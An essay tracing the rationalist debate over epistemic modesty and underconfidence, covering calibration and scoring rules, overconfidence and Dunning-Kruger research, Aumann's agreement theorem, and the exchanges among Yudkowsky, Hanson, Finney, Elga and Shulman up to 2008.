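# The rationalist case against modesty and underconfidence, from the early essays to the 2017 debate

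## What it means to be overconfident or underconfident

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the rationalist case against modesty between 2006 and 2017. It concerns what people should believe and do when they have studied a problem and reached a conclusion that most experts disagree with. A common answer is that they should defer, because experts know more, people overrate themselves, and the lone dissenter is probably wrong. Yudkowsky accepted much of the evidence behind this answer but rejected the policy. He argued that knowing about human error should lead people to test and improve their judgement, and that habitual self-doubt is an error too. In 2017 he named the opposing view "modest epistemology". Gregory Lewis, a doctor and writer in the effective altruism movement, defended a strong version of it the same year.

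Yudkowsky taught himself the subjects he writes about and in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research nonprofit. His main early opponent on this question was his friend Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson drew on a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann to argue that honest, rational people should not go on knowingly disagreeing. Both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of judgement that started in 2006. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community site whose readers came to call themselves rationalists. Many of them also joined effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide where money and careers do the most good.

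These people needed an answer because many of them believed that advanced AI might destroy humanity, and in the mid-2000s few AI researchers took that idea seriously. If outsiders should defer to the field, the Singularity Institute had little reason to exist. If they need not, it is hard to explain why the inventor of a perpetual-motion machine should defer to physicists. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) supported both worries. He described meeting a lawyer who had made up his own theory of physics, and silencing him by asking whether he would advise a friend to argue his own court case. He also asked why, if a risk to humanity were real, more people were not doing something about it, and answered with experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley. When smoke came under the door of a room, 75% of people sitting alone left to report it. Groups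 of three reported it 38% of the time, and a person sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time. Each bystander takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong, so a crowd's inaction can be much weaker evidence than its size suggests.

### Credence, calibration and the price of error

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Calibration is how closely a person's stated credences match how often such claims turn out true. For example, about 80% of the claims to which a well-calibrated person gives 80% are true. Someone is overconfident if their credences are more extreme than their accuracy warrants, and underconfident if they are less extreme. LessWrong's *Underconfidence* entry defines underconfidence slightly differently, as being more uncertain than one's evidence and prior beliefs justify. That is perhaps what people care about,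 but nobody can observe it directly, whereas anybody can count how many of their 80% claims came true. Yudkowsky also uses "underconfidence" more broadly, for failing to attempt what one could do.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalizes inaccurate credences. It is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Suppose an underconfident person says 60% about a set of claims of which 80% are true. Their average score is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20. Saying 80% would have scored 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. An overconfident person who says 80% about claims of which 60% are true scores 0.28 on average, and would have scored 0.24 by saying 60%.

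Under the Brier score, the penalty is 0.04 both for saying 80% about claims that are true 60% of the time and for saying 60% about claims that are true 80% of the time. In general, a person who says p about claims that are true with frequency q scores q(1 − q) + (p − q)² on average. The first term depends on how uncertain the claims are, and the second is the penalty, which is the same whether p is too high or too low by a given amount. So the Brier score gives no reason to prefer humility. Another common rule, which scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, penalizes overconfidence slightly more. In this example, the overconfident person loses about 0.105 and the underconfident one 0.092. A person who claims certainty and is wrong even once gets an infinitely bad score. That is a good reason never to say 100%, but a weak reason to say 60% when you mean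 80%.

A person can be perfectly calibrated without knowing much. Suppose half of a hundred claims are true. Someone who assigns 50% to every claim is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Someone who can sort the claims into one group that is 80% true and another that is 20% true, and assigns those probabilities, is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.16. A person who could sort the claims this way but cautiously assigns 50% to all of them gets the worse score.

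Three more terms recur in the dispute. An epistemic peer is someone as likely as you to judge a given question correctly. The inside view is a judgement based on the details of the case, and the outside view is a judgement based on how similar cases, or similar judges, have turned out. In a study Yudkowsky cites, psychology students predicted when they would hand in their theses by imagining the work ahead, which is the inside view. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted and 7 more than their worst-case prediction. To take the outside view, they would have asked how long last year's students took. For a dissenter, the outside view means asking how people who rejected expert opinion on similar questions have usually fared.

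### The evidence that people are too sure

In the 2000s, a reader of the psychology of judgement would have seen humility as the obvious correction for overconfidence. Plous wrote in a standard textbook, *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, that no problem in the field was "more prevalent and more potentially catastrophic" than overconfidence. In one of the experiments that Yudkowsky collected, people judged which of two causes of death was more common. When they gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right, they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. In another experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answers to general-knowledge questions. Out of 1,000 answers, 426 fell outside the ranges, when only about 20 should have. After another group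 had the problem explained to them and received feedback, the share of answers outside their ranges fell from 34% to 19%, still far above the expected 2%.

Experts did no better in the studies Yudkowsky chose. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, and all seven ranges missed it. In another study, physicians gave patients an 88% chance of pneumonia on average, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it. Yudkowsky also used himself as an example. He had once given a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018, and by 2006 he called this "complete gibberish".

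Some of the overconfidence measured in experiments comes from the choice of questions. Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists objected in the early 1990s that experimenters had picked unrepresentative, tricky questions, where cues that usually work would mislead anyone. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the hard-easy effect in 1977, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) calls regression to the mean the simplest explanation of this effect. If confidence tracks accuracy only noisily, it will vary less than accuracy does. Even without any special vanity, it will then be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high.

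Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, showed that researchers had been using "overconfidence" to mean three different things. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that your answer is accurate, as with Alpert and Raiffa's narrow ranges. On hard tasks people tend to overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they tend to do the reverse. In one study, students put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at 6% on average, when the average chance has to be about 50%.

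Their explanation needs only ordinary probabilistic reasoning. A person starts with an expectation, takes the test, gets a rough sense of how it went, and guesses a score somewhere between the two. She knows even less about how other people did, so her guesses for them stay closer to her starting expectation. If everyone expects to get 5 out of 10 but gets 1, a reasonable test-taker might guess 2 for herself and 3 for the others. She has overestimated her score but placed herself below average. If everyone gets 9 instead, she might guess 8 for herself and 7 for the others, which underestimates her score but places her above average.

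This matters for the dissenter, because "I can judge this question better than they can" is a claim about placement, and people often place themselves too low on hard questions. That finding is limited evidence here, since the studies compared students with other students, and a layperson who disagrees with a profession is in a different position. The evidence for overprecision is stronger. Moore and Healy report that changing how the question is asked makes overprecision larger or smaller but does not reverse it. So the research gives quite strong support to widening one's ranges, and much less to assuming that one is worse than everybody else.

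### The Dunning–Kruger effect and its critics

The best-known study of misplaced confidence, Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), seems to show that people who lack a skill can't tell that they lack it. Kruger and Dunning gave Cornell undergraduates tests of humour, logic and grammar and asked them to guess their percentile rank. The bottom quarter on humour (scored by agreement with professional comedians) were at the 12th percentile on average but guessed the 58th. The bottom quarter on logic were also at the 12th but put their test score at the 62nd, and the bottom quarter on grammar were at the 10th but guessed the 61st. The top quarter underestimated themselves, guessing the 68th percentile on logic when they were at the 86th, and the 70th on grammar when they were at the 89th.

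Kruger and Dunning proposed that unskilled people carry a double burden, because the knowledge needed to write a grammatical sentence is the same knowledge needed to notice an ungrammatical one. To test this, they brought back the top and bottom quarters of students some weeks after a grammar test and had them grade five other students' papers. The top group's grades tracked the true scores better (an average correlation of 0.66 against 0.37). After seeing the papers, the top group also raised their estimates of their own rank, while the bottom group did not lower theirs. The skilled students had judged their own work about right but had assumed that everyone else found the test as easy as they did. Competent people can thus become too modest by overestimating others, and seeing other people's work partly corrects this.

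The statistical objection is that much of this pattern would appear anyway. A test score is part skill and part luck, and the people at the bottom have on average been unlucky, so their guesses will look too high. Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and replied that regression to the mean alone should produce errors of equal size at the top and the bottom, whereas the errors at the bottom were much larger. But regression, combined with most people's belief that they are somewhat above average, would produce that asymmetry. If every student in the logic study had guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would have been 53 points too high and the top quarter 21 points too low, close to the actual gaps of 50 and 18.

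McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested the two accounts directly in a preregistered study. They gave 151 current and former students 48 visual puzzles to measure skill, then 90 more on which the students rated their confidence after every answer. Using separate puzzles to measure skill and confidence removes most of the luck problem. The classic pattern still appeared when students guessed their overall results, but on individual puzzles the weaker students were less confident than the stronger ones. The weaker students were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but only to the extent that they had less information to go on. In the statistical model, poor performance accounted for the classic pattern, and differences in self-insight had a weak effect in the opposite direction.

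In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) answered an earlier article by two of the same researchers. He pointed to a study that sorted economics students by their grades in previous courses and still found the effect, though it was somewhat smaller. He also cited cases where regression seems irrelevant. In one, 36 of 95 medical students failed a resuscitation test, and three of the 36 knew they had failed before they saw the video. He also observed, fairly, that people still misjudge themselves, whatever the cause.

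The dispute continues. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, used 18 ability tests from a British birth cohort and found that self-assessment tracks ability less closely among the less able. Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, argue that overconfidence signals real ability. They reanalysed large replication datasets, allowing for chance in both scores and predictions, and found that the most able people were the most overconfident, according to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (2026) again found that people who knew less were less confident, item by item. The popular claim that ignorance breeds unusual certainty looks wrong as a general rule. It seems safer to say that people are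 poor at guessing their own rank, and that their confidence on particular questions is a real but weak sign of skill.

Dissent from science may be a special case. Brown's *When 1,173 US adults in a 2022 study could bet on beating...* (2026) describes a 2022 study of 1,173 US adults in which the people most opposed to the scientific consensus overrated their knowledge the most, and lost money as a result when they bet on their scores. Dunning calls one way this happens "epistemic trespassing", in which someone able in one field assumes equal standing in another. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with David Dunning of Dunning Kruger fame* (2024), he applies the term to everyone, including the very intelligent. The outside view has some force here, because a dissenter belongs to a group that on average overrates itself, and needs some evidence of being an exception beyond a feeling of understanding.

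### Both errors in the same data

Meanwhile, other psychology studies had found that people looked underconfident. When given evidence, they moved their probabilities too little and stayed too near the middle of the scale. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that the findings of overconfidence and underconfidence need not conflict, because random error in judgement can produce both from the same set of answers.

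The same judge can look underconfident or overconfident depending on how the claims are grouped. Suppose the evidence supports 80% confidence in 60 claims and 20% confidence in another 60. A judge gives the right figure for 50 claims of each kind but mixes up the two figures for the other ten. Across the 60 claims that deserve 80%, the judge's average credence is 70%, which looks like underconfidence. Of the 60 claims to which the judge gave 80%, however, 50 deserve 80% and ten deserve 20%, so on average 42 of them, or 70%, will come true, which looks like overconfidence.

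People deciding what to believe know what credence they feel inclined to give, but not what the evidence really supports. So even an unbiased but error-prone judge has reason to moderate strong convictions somewhat, and a noisier judge has reason to moderate them more. The right amount depends on the individual, who can estimate it from a record of their own past predictions but not from averages over students. In some matters the correction should go the other way, toward more confidence. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which 24 people choosing between two job offers were on average 66% confident of which they would take, and 23 of them took the offer they had predicted.

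He also warned that this whole body of research is "dangerous knowledge" because it is so tempting to use on other people. A dissenter who learns that experts are overconfident, and discounts their certainty but not his own, becomes slower to notice his mistakes than if he had never heard of calibration. If he discounts both, he still has to work out which side is more likely to be right.

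## The argument that disagreement requires deference, and the first replies, 1976 to 2008

The research on overconfidence gives a dissenter a statistical reason for caution, and economists added a logical one. If two people trust each other's judgement and each knows what the other thinks, their continued disagreement suggests that at least one of them is reasoning badly.

### Aumann's theorem

The logical argument rests on a short proof in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It shows that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in an event are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. A prior is the set of credences a person would have before getting any private information, so two people with the same prior would hold the same credences if they had the same information. Aumann also assumed that both people update in the Bayesian way, which means that when they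 learn something, they drop the possibilities it rules out and keep the relative odds of the rest. He assumed too that each knows what kinds of information the other might have received, though not what the other did receive.

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, illustrates the idea in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* with two children who have mud on their foreheads, each of whom can see only the other's. A teacher announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether they know if their own forehead is muddy. Neither does at first, but both do when the teacher asks again, because each has worked out that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have known the answer the first time. Both children could already see that at least one of them was muddy,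 but they learned from the announcement that the other knew it too.

Aumann's proof works by averaging. Two people, A and B, each have information that divides the possible states of the world into cells. Each knows which of their own cells contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states inside it. If their credences in an event are common knowledge, there is a set of states, M, that both know contains the true state, both know that both know it, and so on. M is made up of whole cells of A's, and A's credence in the event is a in every one of them, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given M is an average of A's credences in those cells, so it also equals a. M is also made up of whole cells of B's, so by the same reasoning the probability equals B's credence, b. With a common prior, the event has only one probability given M, so a = b.

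An example shows how two people, A and B, might get there by talking. Suppose there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. The event happens in states 3 and 4, and the true state is 1. A can tell only whether the state is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. B can tell only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or equal to 9. A knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so A announces a credence of 1/3 in the event. This rules out 7, 8 and 9, where A would have said 0, but B had already ruled those out. B knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and announces 1/2. A learns nothing useful from this either, and repeats 1/3.

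That repetition changes B's mind. If the state had been 4, A would at first have been unable to tell 4, 5 and 6 apart, and B's answer of 1/2 would have ruled out 5 and 6, making A certain. Since A stayed at 1/3, B can rule out 4 and moves all the way to A's credence of 1/3, while A has not moved. They have also agreed on a credence of 1/3 in an event that did not happen, so agreement between perfect reasoners does not guarantee that they have found the truth.

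Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer who wrote for Overcoming Bias, used two coins to show that agreeing is different from averaging. Two fair coins are flipped, and two people estimate the probability that both landed heads. One learns that the first coin is heads, the other learns that the second is heads, and each says 50%. Each then realizes that the other would have said 0% if the other's coin had been tails, so both move to 100%. In another version, they start out disagreeing. Both know that the first coin lands heads 60% of the time, so the person who has learned that it is heads says 50%, and the other says 60%. Both then move to 100%, and averaging their estimates to 55% would have been a mistake.

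People can also agree without having shared what they know. Suppose two people each see a different fair coin after it is flipped, and the question is whether the coins match. Each person gives a probability of 1/2 whatever they saw, so neither learns anything from the other's answer. They will keep agreeing on 1/2, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. Anyone who wants the truth should therefore share evidence as well as credences.

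How far the theorem applies to real people depends mostly on its assumption of a common prior. Aumann noted that the economist John Harsanyi had defended this assumption by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different credences. But Aumann added that the theorem might be evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. A reader can therefore conclude either that such people are irrational or that rational people can start from different priors.

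### Cowen and Hanson on honest disagreement

In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Tyler Cowen and his George Mason colleague Robin Hanson imagined John and Mary looking out of nearby windows as a car speeds away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Mary has no good reason to give her own impression extra weight simply because it is hers. If she has better eyesight than John, both of them should give her impression more weight. If they disagree about whose eyesight is better, they should combine what they know about that too.

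Cowen and Hanson argued that Aumann's conclusion still holds when most of his assumptions are relaxed. John and Mary need not know each other's exact estimates, as long as they are mutually aware that John thinks the car is at least as old as Mary does. They also need not be certain that they have understood each other. If each thinks there is only a small chance of a lie or a misunderstanding, the gap between their estimates must also be small. They do not have to be fully rational, either. Cowen and Hanson compared a person to a company with many irrational employees and a rational chief executive, who treats what the employees tell her as data and corrects for their biases before the company makes a statement.

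Real people also cannot do all the calculations that a perfect Bayesian would. Cowen and Hanson call someone a "Bayesian wannabe" if she wants her estimates to be as close as possible to a perfect Bayesian's. Hanson had proved in 2003 that if two wannabes make a few simple calculations and still agree to disagree about a matter of fact, they must also be willing to disagree about something that has the same value in every possible state of the world, such as the answer to a multiplication problem. Private information about the world doesn't help answer such a question, so differences in information cannot fully explain their disagreement, which must come partly from how they think. Someone who does not know which way of thinking is most reliable would do better to average over several than to trust only her own.

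Anyone can check one consequence of this theory in conversation. If John says the car is six years old and Mary replies that it is three, a rational Mary should be unable to predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below three. Real people can usually predict that it will be above three, because others tend to stick at least partly to their views. Rational people should also converge quickly. Cowen and Hanson cite Aaronson's result that, on any topic, after two Bayesians exchange about a thousand bits (roughly 125 typed characters), there is less than a 10% chance that they still differ by more than 10%.

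The common prior assumption cannot be relaxed, because people with different priors can disagree forever without either making a mistake in updating. Cowen and Hanson asked which differences in priors people accept in others, and left open which differences are rational. In their view, most disagreement comes from self-favouring priors. For example, John believes, without needing evidence, that he reasons better than Mary, and accepts that if he had been Mary he would have believed the opposite. People dislike this in others, and complain about a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest, or a manager who trusts his own engineering judgement over that of better-qualified staff. Yet in one survey 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and in another almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders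 in their field.

Cowen and Hanson therefore called typical disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break a standard they hold others to and hide this from themselves, not that they lie. They also gave a reason to think the standard is correct. Some physical process gave Mary her prior. If she thinks it could just as easily have given hers to John and his to her, it is hard to see why she should keep preferring her own. This seems to me the part of the paper that somebody who trusts his own judgement over expert opinion would find hardest to answer.

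The evidence for self-favouring priors is less general than Cowen and Hanson suggest. Moore and Healy's later experiments found that people tend to place themselves below others on hard tasks, which does not fit a fixed belief that one reasons better than others. Cowen and Hanson also roughly estimated how rare honest truth-seekers must be. If one person in ten thousand were one, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations, there should be about a thousand pairs who had stopped disagreeing on topics where self-favouring opinions matter. They knew of no such pairs, apart from possible cases of cult-like devotion, but a thousand pairs among two billion people would be very easy to miss.

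They cautiously suggested that a person could look for signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, strong emotion or an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, and disagree only with people who show more of these signs than they do. They warned that self-deceivers would pick whichever signs favoured them.

### Finney's majority and Elga's peers

On 20 March 2007, Finney went beyond agreement between two people and proposed "philosophical majoritarianism" on Overcoming Bias. As Hanson quotes him in *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, Finney held that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is a better guide to the truth than his own judgement, and that because people are biased toward overconfidence, they should depart from it only for very strong reasons. A blogger replied the same day in *Believing in the Majority* (2007), taking the post for a thought experiment.

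The mathematical argument for majoritarianism is sound but limited. Suppose three people guess 10, 20 and 60 when the true number is 22. Their squared errors average about 531, but their average guess is 30, which has a squared error of only 64. The squared error of the average guess always equals the average squared error minus the variance of the guesses, so it can never exceed the average squared error. But the person who guessed 20 would have lost accuracy by switching to 30, so majoritarianism is good advice for her only if she can't tell that her guess is the better one.

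Hanson was sympathetic but listed more than a dozen questions a majoritarian would have to answer. One was how to average probabilities. If one person gives a claim 90% and another gives it 99.9%, the ordinary average is about 95%, but the geometric average of their odds corresponds to about 99%. He also asked whether to count babies, people who do not understand the question, and people not yet born, and what to do when the average differs from the view of the obvious experts or the price in a large betting market. Whoever answers these questions has to use their own judgement, so majoritarianism cannot entirely replace individual judgement.

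Most people are not majoritarians, which makes majoritarianism awkward to hold. Finney replied that overconfidence biases people against it. Yudkowsky objected that if Finney could dismiss the majority as biased about majoritarianism, there was better reason to dismiss it about God or evolution. Hanson defended Finney on the ground that majoritarianism required this one exception. Yudkowsky answered that a method of reasoning does not work just because someone's approach requires it, and that flipping coins will not produce an accurate map of a city. Hanson gave a better defence in his own post, arguing that even people who think they are unusually good judges should grant that an average person would do well to follow the average, so they may agree with Finney about everyone except themselves.

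If everybody deferred, the majority's opinion would also become less informative, since each person would be repeating what the others had said. Finney (2008), in *Naming beliefs*, discussed a reader's complaint that people lacked a good name for the beliefs they would hold if they did not defer, and suggested that these beliefs were arguably more useful to know. A person can report both an impression, which is what they would think if they judged the evidence for themselves, and an all-things-considered belief, which takes account of what other people think.

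Philosophers were meanwhile debating a narrower question, about disagreement between two people who consider each other epistemic peers. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defended the "equal weight view", under which you should think a peer who disagrees with you is as likely to be right as you are. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and you think beforehand that you are equally good at it. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right each time you disagreed, after a hundred disagreements you would expect to have been right about seventy times, and you could conclude that you were the better judge without finding out which horses had won. Elga calls this conclusion absurd, and the example is a strong argument against favouring your own view merely because it is yours.

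The main reply was that peers who disagree need not split the difference. On this "right reasons" view, which Elga attributes to the philosopher Thomas Kelly, the person who assessed the evidence correctly at first may reasonably keep that assessment, and the one who made the mistake should change theirs. The view is plausible as a judgment of who reasoned well, but it is much less useful as advice, since both people think they have read the evidence correctly and cannot find out which of them has by re-examining their own conclusions.

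Elga's view is less rigid than the phrase "equal weight" suggests. He thinks your confidence should match how likely you would have thought you were to be right before working through the question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and you get $28 while your friend gets $280. You can reasonably favour your own answer, because you would have said in advance that if your friend's answer ever struck you as absurd, your friend had probably slipped. But if your friend finds your answer just as absurd, and each of you has been wrong in half of such cases, your confidence in your answer should return to 50%.

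Critics said that the equal weight view would force people to give up all their controversial opinions. Elga replied that on controversial questions people rarely count their opponents as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and they have already disagreed about whether humans have souls and whether rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of those earlier questions, so she does not expect Beth to be as reliable on abortion. This lets Ann keep her convictions, but it also lets Beth dismiss Ann in the same way, and it lets a dissenter who rejects a profession's whole framework dismiss the profession. Elga left open how a person should rate other people's judgement in the first place, and most real disputes about deference depend on the answer.

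### Yudkowsky's "Modesty Argument"

Yudkowsky had attacked the demand for agreement a few months earlier in "The Modesty Argument", posted on Overcoming Bias on 10 December 2006. He used the name for the claim that when human beings have common knowledge that they disagree about a simple fact, each should move toward the other until they agree. He specified "human beings" in response to Finney's coins, since ideal Bayesians would never reach common knowledge of a disagreement. LessWrong Wiki's *Modesty argument* entry has "rational agents" instead, which loses this point. Finney doubted that anybody would defend the argument as stated, and another commenter pointed out that Hanson already allowed for evidence that one side was less rational. Yudkowsky invited them to supply a better version. He also said that he would follow the modest procedure himself with somebody he saw as an equal.

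His first objection was that modesty gets the theorem backwards. Five accurate maps of a city will agree with each other, but so can five useless maps drawn at home with the curtains closed. Aumann's Bayesians try only to be accurate, and they agree as a result. People who try to agree won't necessarily become accurate. This seems right, and Finney's coins support it, because two people who had averaged their credences would have missed the answer.

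Yudkowsky granted that averaging improves people's combined score. He imagined a creationist proposing that they both assign 50% to natural selection. Suppose Yudkowsky starts at 99% and the creationist at 1%. If natural selection is true, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.9801, an average of 0.49. If both switch to 50%, each scores 0.25, which improves the average but makes Yudkowsky's own score far worse. He wrote that he might accept such a deal out of kindness to the creationist, but that it would give him no reason to think creationism more likely.

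A defender of modesty can answer that neither person knows which of them is the fool. The creationist is just as sure that it is Yudkowsky, and somebody who didn't know which of the two they were would take the deal. Gregory Lewis made a related appeal to symmetry in 2017. Yudkowsky had already replied that people who are awake know it, even though people who are dreaming don't know that they are dreaming. Talking yourself into doubting that you are awake right now would only make you less accurate. He returned to this case in 2017 with a more formal version involving what he called Rule M.

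The example of the dreamer shows that two people can make the same claim on very different grounds, but it is an unusually favourable case. People who are awake have plenty of evidence that dreamers lack, and they are hardly ever wrong about whether they are awake. In a dispute about economics or AI, people who are wrong often feel just as sure as people who are right, so a feeling of certainty is much weaker evidence.

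Yudkowsky added the thought experiment that had first turned him against modesty. He had once believed that if people who feel 99% certain are right 70% of the time, then anyone who feels 99% certain should say 70%. He then asked what the first superintelligent AI ought to think. Almost everybody who had ever believed themselves superintelligent would have been wrong, and most of them mentally ill, but it would be strange for the AI to conclude from this that it was probably a psychiatric patient. He admitted that he could not say exactly why the AI was entitled to put itself in a different class, or fully explain where the modesty argument failed.

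Yudkowsky also complained that people who professed modesty did not practise it. He had twice seen a scientist accept that a pet theory was probably wrong, then carry on exactly as before because science benefits when scientists pursue their own ideas. A scientist can sensibly work on a long shot, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the scientist already knew about this benefit when making the original plans. If the chance of success has since fallen by orders of magnitude, the plans should probably change. He conceded that this hypocrisy would not make modesty wrong.

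### Verizon and the question of who is the exception

A telephone bill had prompted the essay. Verizon, an American phone company, had quoted a customer named George a price of 0.002 cents per kilobyte for using data in Canada. According to *Verizon and Basic Math*, he used 35,893 kilobytes, which should have cost 71.8 cents. Verizon charged him $71 because its system used a price of 0.002 dollars per kilobyte, a hundred times the quoted rate. George recorded his call to customer service, and Popken (2006) published the text in *Transcript*. He spoke to five levels of staff, up to a floor manager, and none of them could see the difference between 0.002 cents and 0.002 dollars. The manager told him that everybody he had spoken to had said the same thing. Verizon gave him a full refund after the recording attracted attention, but Techdirt's *Verizon Draws More Attention To Telco's Dubious Math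 Skills* reported that it was still quoting the wrong price in mid-December.

Yudkowsky asked whether George should have started to doubt his arithmetic because five levels of experienced staff told him he was wrong. George surely should not have, but the case is a weaker argument against deferring to experts than it looks. He could check the sum in seconds, and almost anybody outside Verizon who understood decimals would have agreed with him. Experts also agree with Yudkowsky against the creationist. The two cases are reasons not to meet every opponent halfway, but they don't show that a layperson should keep disagreeing with a profession.

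Hanson replied in the comments that he could criticize disagreement without having a complete recipe for resolving it. Someone who gives 0.3 to a claim and 0.9 to its negation has made a mistake, and rescaling the figures to 0.25 and 0.75 is a reasonable repair even if other figures would be better. He saw moving to a middle view as the same kind of repair. He then asked how people can tell that they are in one of these lopsided cases, since the impression of being in one is very unreliable and people are far too quick to trust it. He grouped people with severe delusions with parrots and chatbots, as cases so obviously broken to so many observers that self-interest probably plays little part in the judgement. On creationism he would go with the rough middle of expert opinion, though he admitted that choosing the experts was hard. He suspected a selection effect in the Verizon example, because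 people share the recording on account of the company being wrong, whereas in most disputes the customer is probably the one who is wrong.

Carl Shulman, a commenter who later worked on AI risk, answered Hanson's question by proposing to look for signs of good judgement that do not depend on the disputed issue. A superintelligent AI can prove what it is by doing things no patient could. Creationists know less science on average and hold more of other dubious beliefs, and the well-informed exceptions have usually been under strong social pressure, such as a religious upbringing. George might have scored highly on mathematics tests. He could also have noticed that the staff were all reading from the same computer display, so their five opinions were worth little more than one. And he could have noticed that admitting the mistake might have forced Verizon to cut many other bills by 99%.

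Shulman applied the same idea to choosing experts. If a smaller group resembles the whole field except that its members show stronger signs of good reasoning, one should prefer the smaller group, and keep narrowing until the noise from having so few opinions outweighs the gain in quality. When Hanson said that customers are usually wrong, Shulman agreed that George should start from that if it was all he knew. But George knew more, and could place himself in a smaller class of customers who are usually right. The danger is that people will keep choosing smaller classes until they find one that favours them. Shulman suggested that how to balance this danger against the benefit of using more information was largely an empirical question. His answer seems the most useful in the exchange because it gives a dissenter something to check. It is most useful to people with test scores or a track record,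 and much less useful to someone whose only evidence of good judgement is the disputed conclusion.

Finney came to doubt that the theorem offered much practical guidance. In *Modesty in a Disagreeable World* he retold a joke about a rabbi who tells each of two quarrelling neighbours that he is right. When the rabbi's wife objects that they cannot both be right, he says she is right too. A person who defers to whoever is in front of them will behave like the rabbi, which is irrational, because if you can predict that talking to someone will move you toward their view, you should have moved already. Finney concluded that lifelong partisans do not meet Aumann's conditions, and that people have to decide controversial questions on grounds other than the irrationality of disagreement.

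### Disagreement in practice

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in June 2008 with examples of his own disagreements with experts. In *The rhythm of disagreement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) and a follow-up post, he gave no fixed rule, but he was less willing to disagree with a large majority than with a small one, and less willing outside his own field than inside it. He had been half right in a disagreement with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose revised analysis he now accepted on trust, and wrong in a confident disagreement with the roboticist Sebastian Thrun. He rejected Aumann's Orthodox Judaism without hesitation, although Aumann had proved the agreement theorem.

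As a teenager, Yudkowsky had thought that only arguments should count, not people's authority. He now called this naive, but said the habit had taught him to look closely at arguments. He refused to use that benefit as an excuse. In his view, someone who knows they are probably wrong should give up the belief immediately, even if holding on to it would teach them something.

In practice, Yudkowsky asked how likely it was that the other person knew something he did not. He did not also ask what they must have concluded from his own refusal to agree, and so on, because he had never seen a case where that would have helped. When Hanson asked why he disagreed with Roger Schank, a well-known older AI researcher, about the prospects for general AI, Yudkowsky replied that Schank's methods were out of date and that his prediction read more like discouragement than the product of a careful model.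 In quantum mechanics, Yudkowsky was sure that wavefunctions, the mathematical objects that describe physical systems, do not collapse to a single outcome when someone makes a measurement. He wrote that he was more sure of this than of any general principle about when to disagree, so he set aside his usual reasons for not arguing with physicists about physics.

Hanson could fairly have repeated his question here, because people who are wrong about physics, like the lawyer with a home-made theory whom Yudkowsky had once silenced, also find their own conclusions more obvious than any rule that would restrain them. Yudkowsky acknowledged the risk. He wrote that no set of rules would keep people safe, and that anyone who insisted on disagreeing with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann about physics would be hurting themselves. But he thought that people who push a field forward must sometimes disagree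 with their elders, and must learn from practice when to do so. He described only a handful of cases, which he chose himself and which include at least one clear mistake, so they cannot show how well he had learned this.

Yudkowsky ended with a taxi ride he had shared with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. After pooling the fare, they found an extra twenty-dollar bill, and each thought it belonged to the other. Bostrom gave a 15% chance that it was his own, and Yudkowsky gave 20%. They split the money in proportion to these probabilities, $8.57 to Bostrom and $11.43 to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote that this was the only time he had seen anyone use a method inspired by Aumann in real life.

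## Humility, effort and the sin of underconfidence, 2006 to 2009

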